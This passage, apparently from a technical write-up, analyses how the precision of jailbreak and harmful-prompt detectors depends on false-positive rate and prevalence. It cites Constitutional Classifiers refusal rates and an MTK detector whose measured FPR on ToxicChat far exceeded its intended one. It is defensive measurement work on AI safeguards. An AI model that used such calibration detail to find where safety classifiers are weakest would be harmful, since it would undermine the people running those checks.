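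| FPR, with a TPR of 80% | Precision at 1% prevalence | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 45% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 44% | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 94% | 62% | 14% |

Readers can also start from the precision they need:

highest acceptable FPR = TPR × (π / (1−π)) × ((1 − precision) / precision).

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector with a TPR of 80% needs an FPR of about 0.08% for half of its alerts to be correct. A published TPR at 1% FPR doesn't show whether the detector can keep a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 0.08%.

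Some deployed systems run at such low rates, including Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an earlier version increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the newer version refused 0.05% of production traffic, a twentieth of the 1% false-positive rate usually used in benchmarks.

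Precision calculated from TPR, FPR and prevalence is accurate only if the FPR is accurate. With its Dolly threshold, which was intended to give an FPR of 5%, MTK had a mean TPR of 0.965 on Llama-2, but its measured FPR on ToxicChat was 23.6%. At a prevalence of 1%, the intended FPR would give a precision of 16%, while the measured FPR gives 4%.

A team can check the FPR on its own traffic without labelling much of it. When positives are much rarer than false alarms, the share of all items flagged is close to the FPR. In the example with 0.1% harmful prompts, the detector flags 1.08% of the traffic and its FPR is 1%. The team can therefore choose a threshold from unlabelled traffic, but it still needs labelled attacks to measure the share the detector catches at that threshold.
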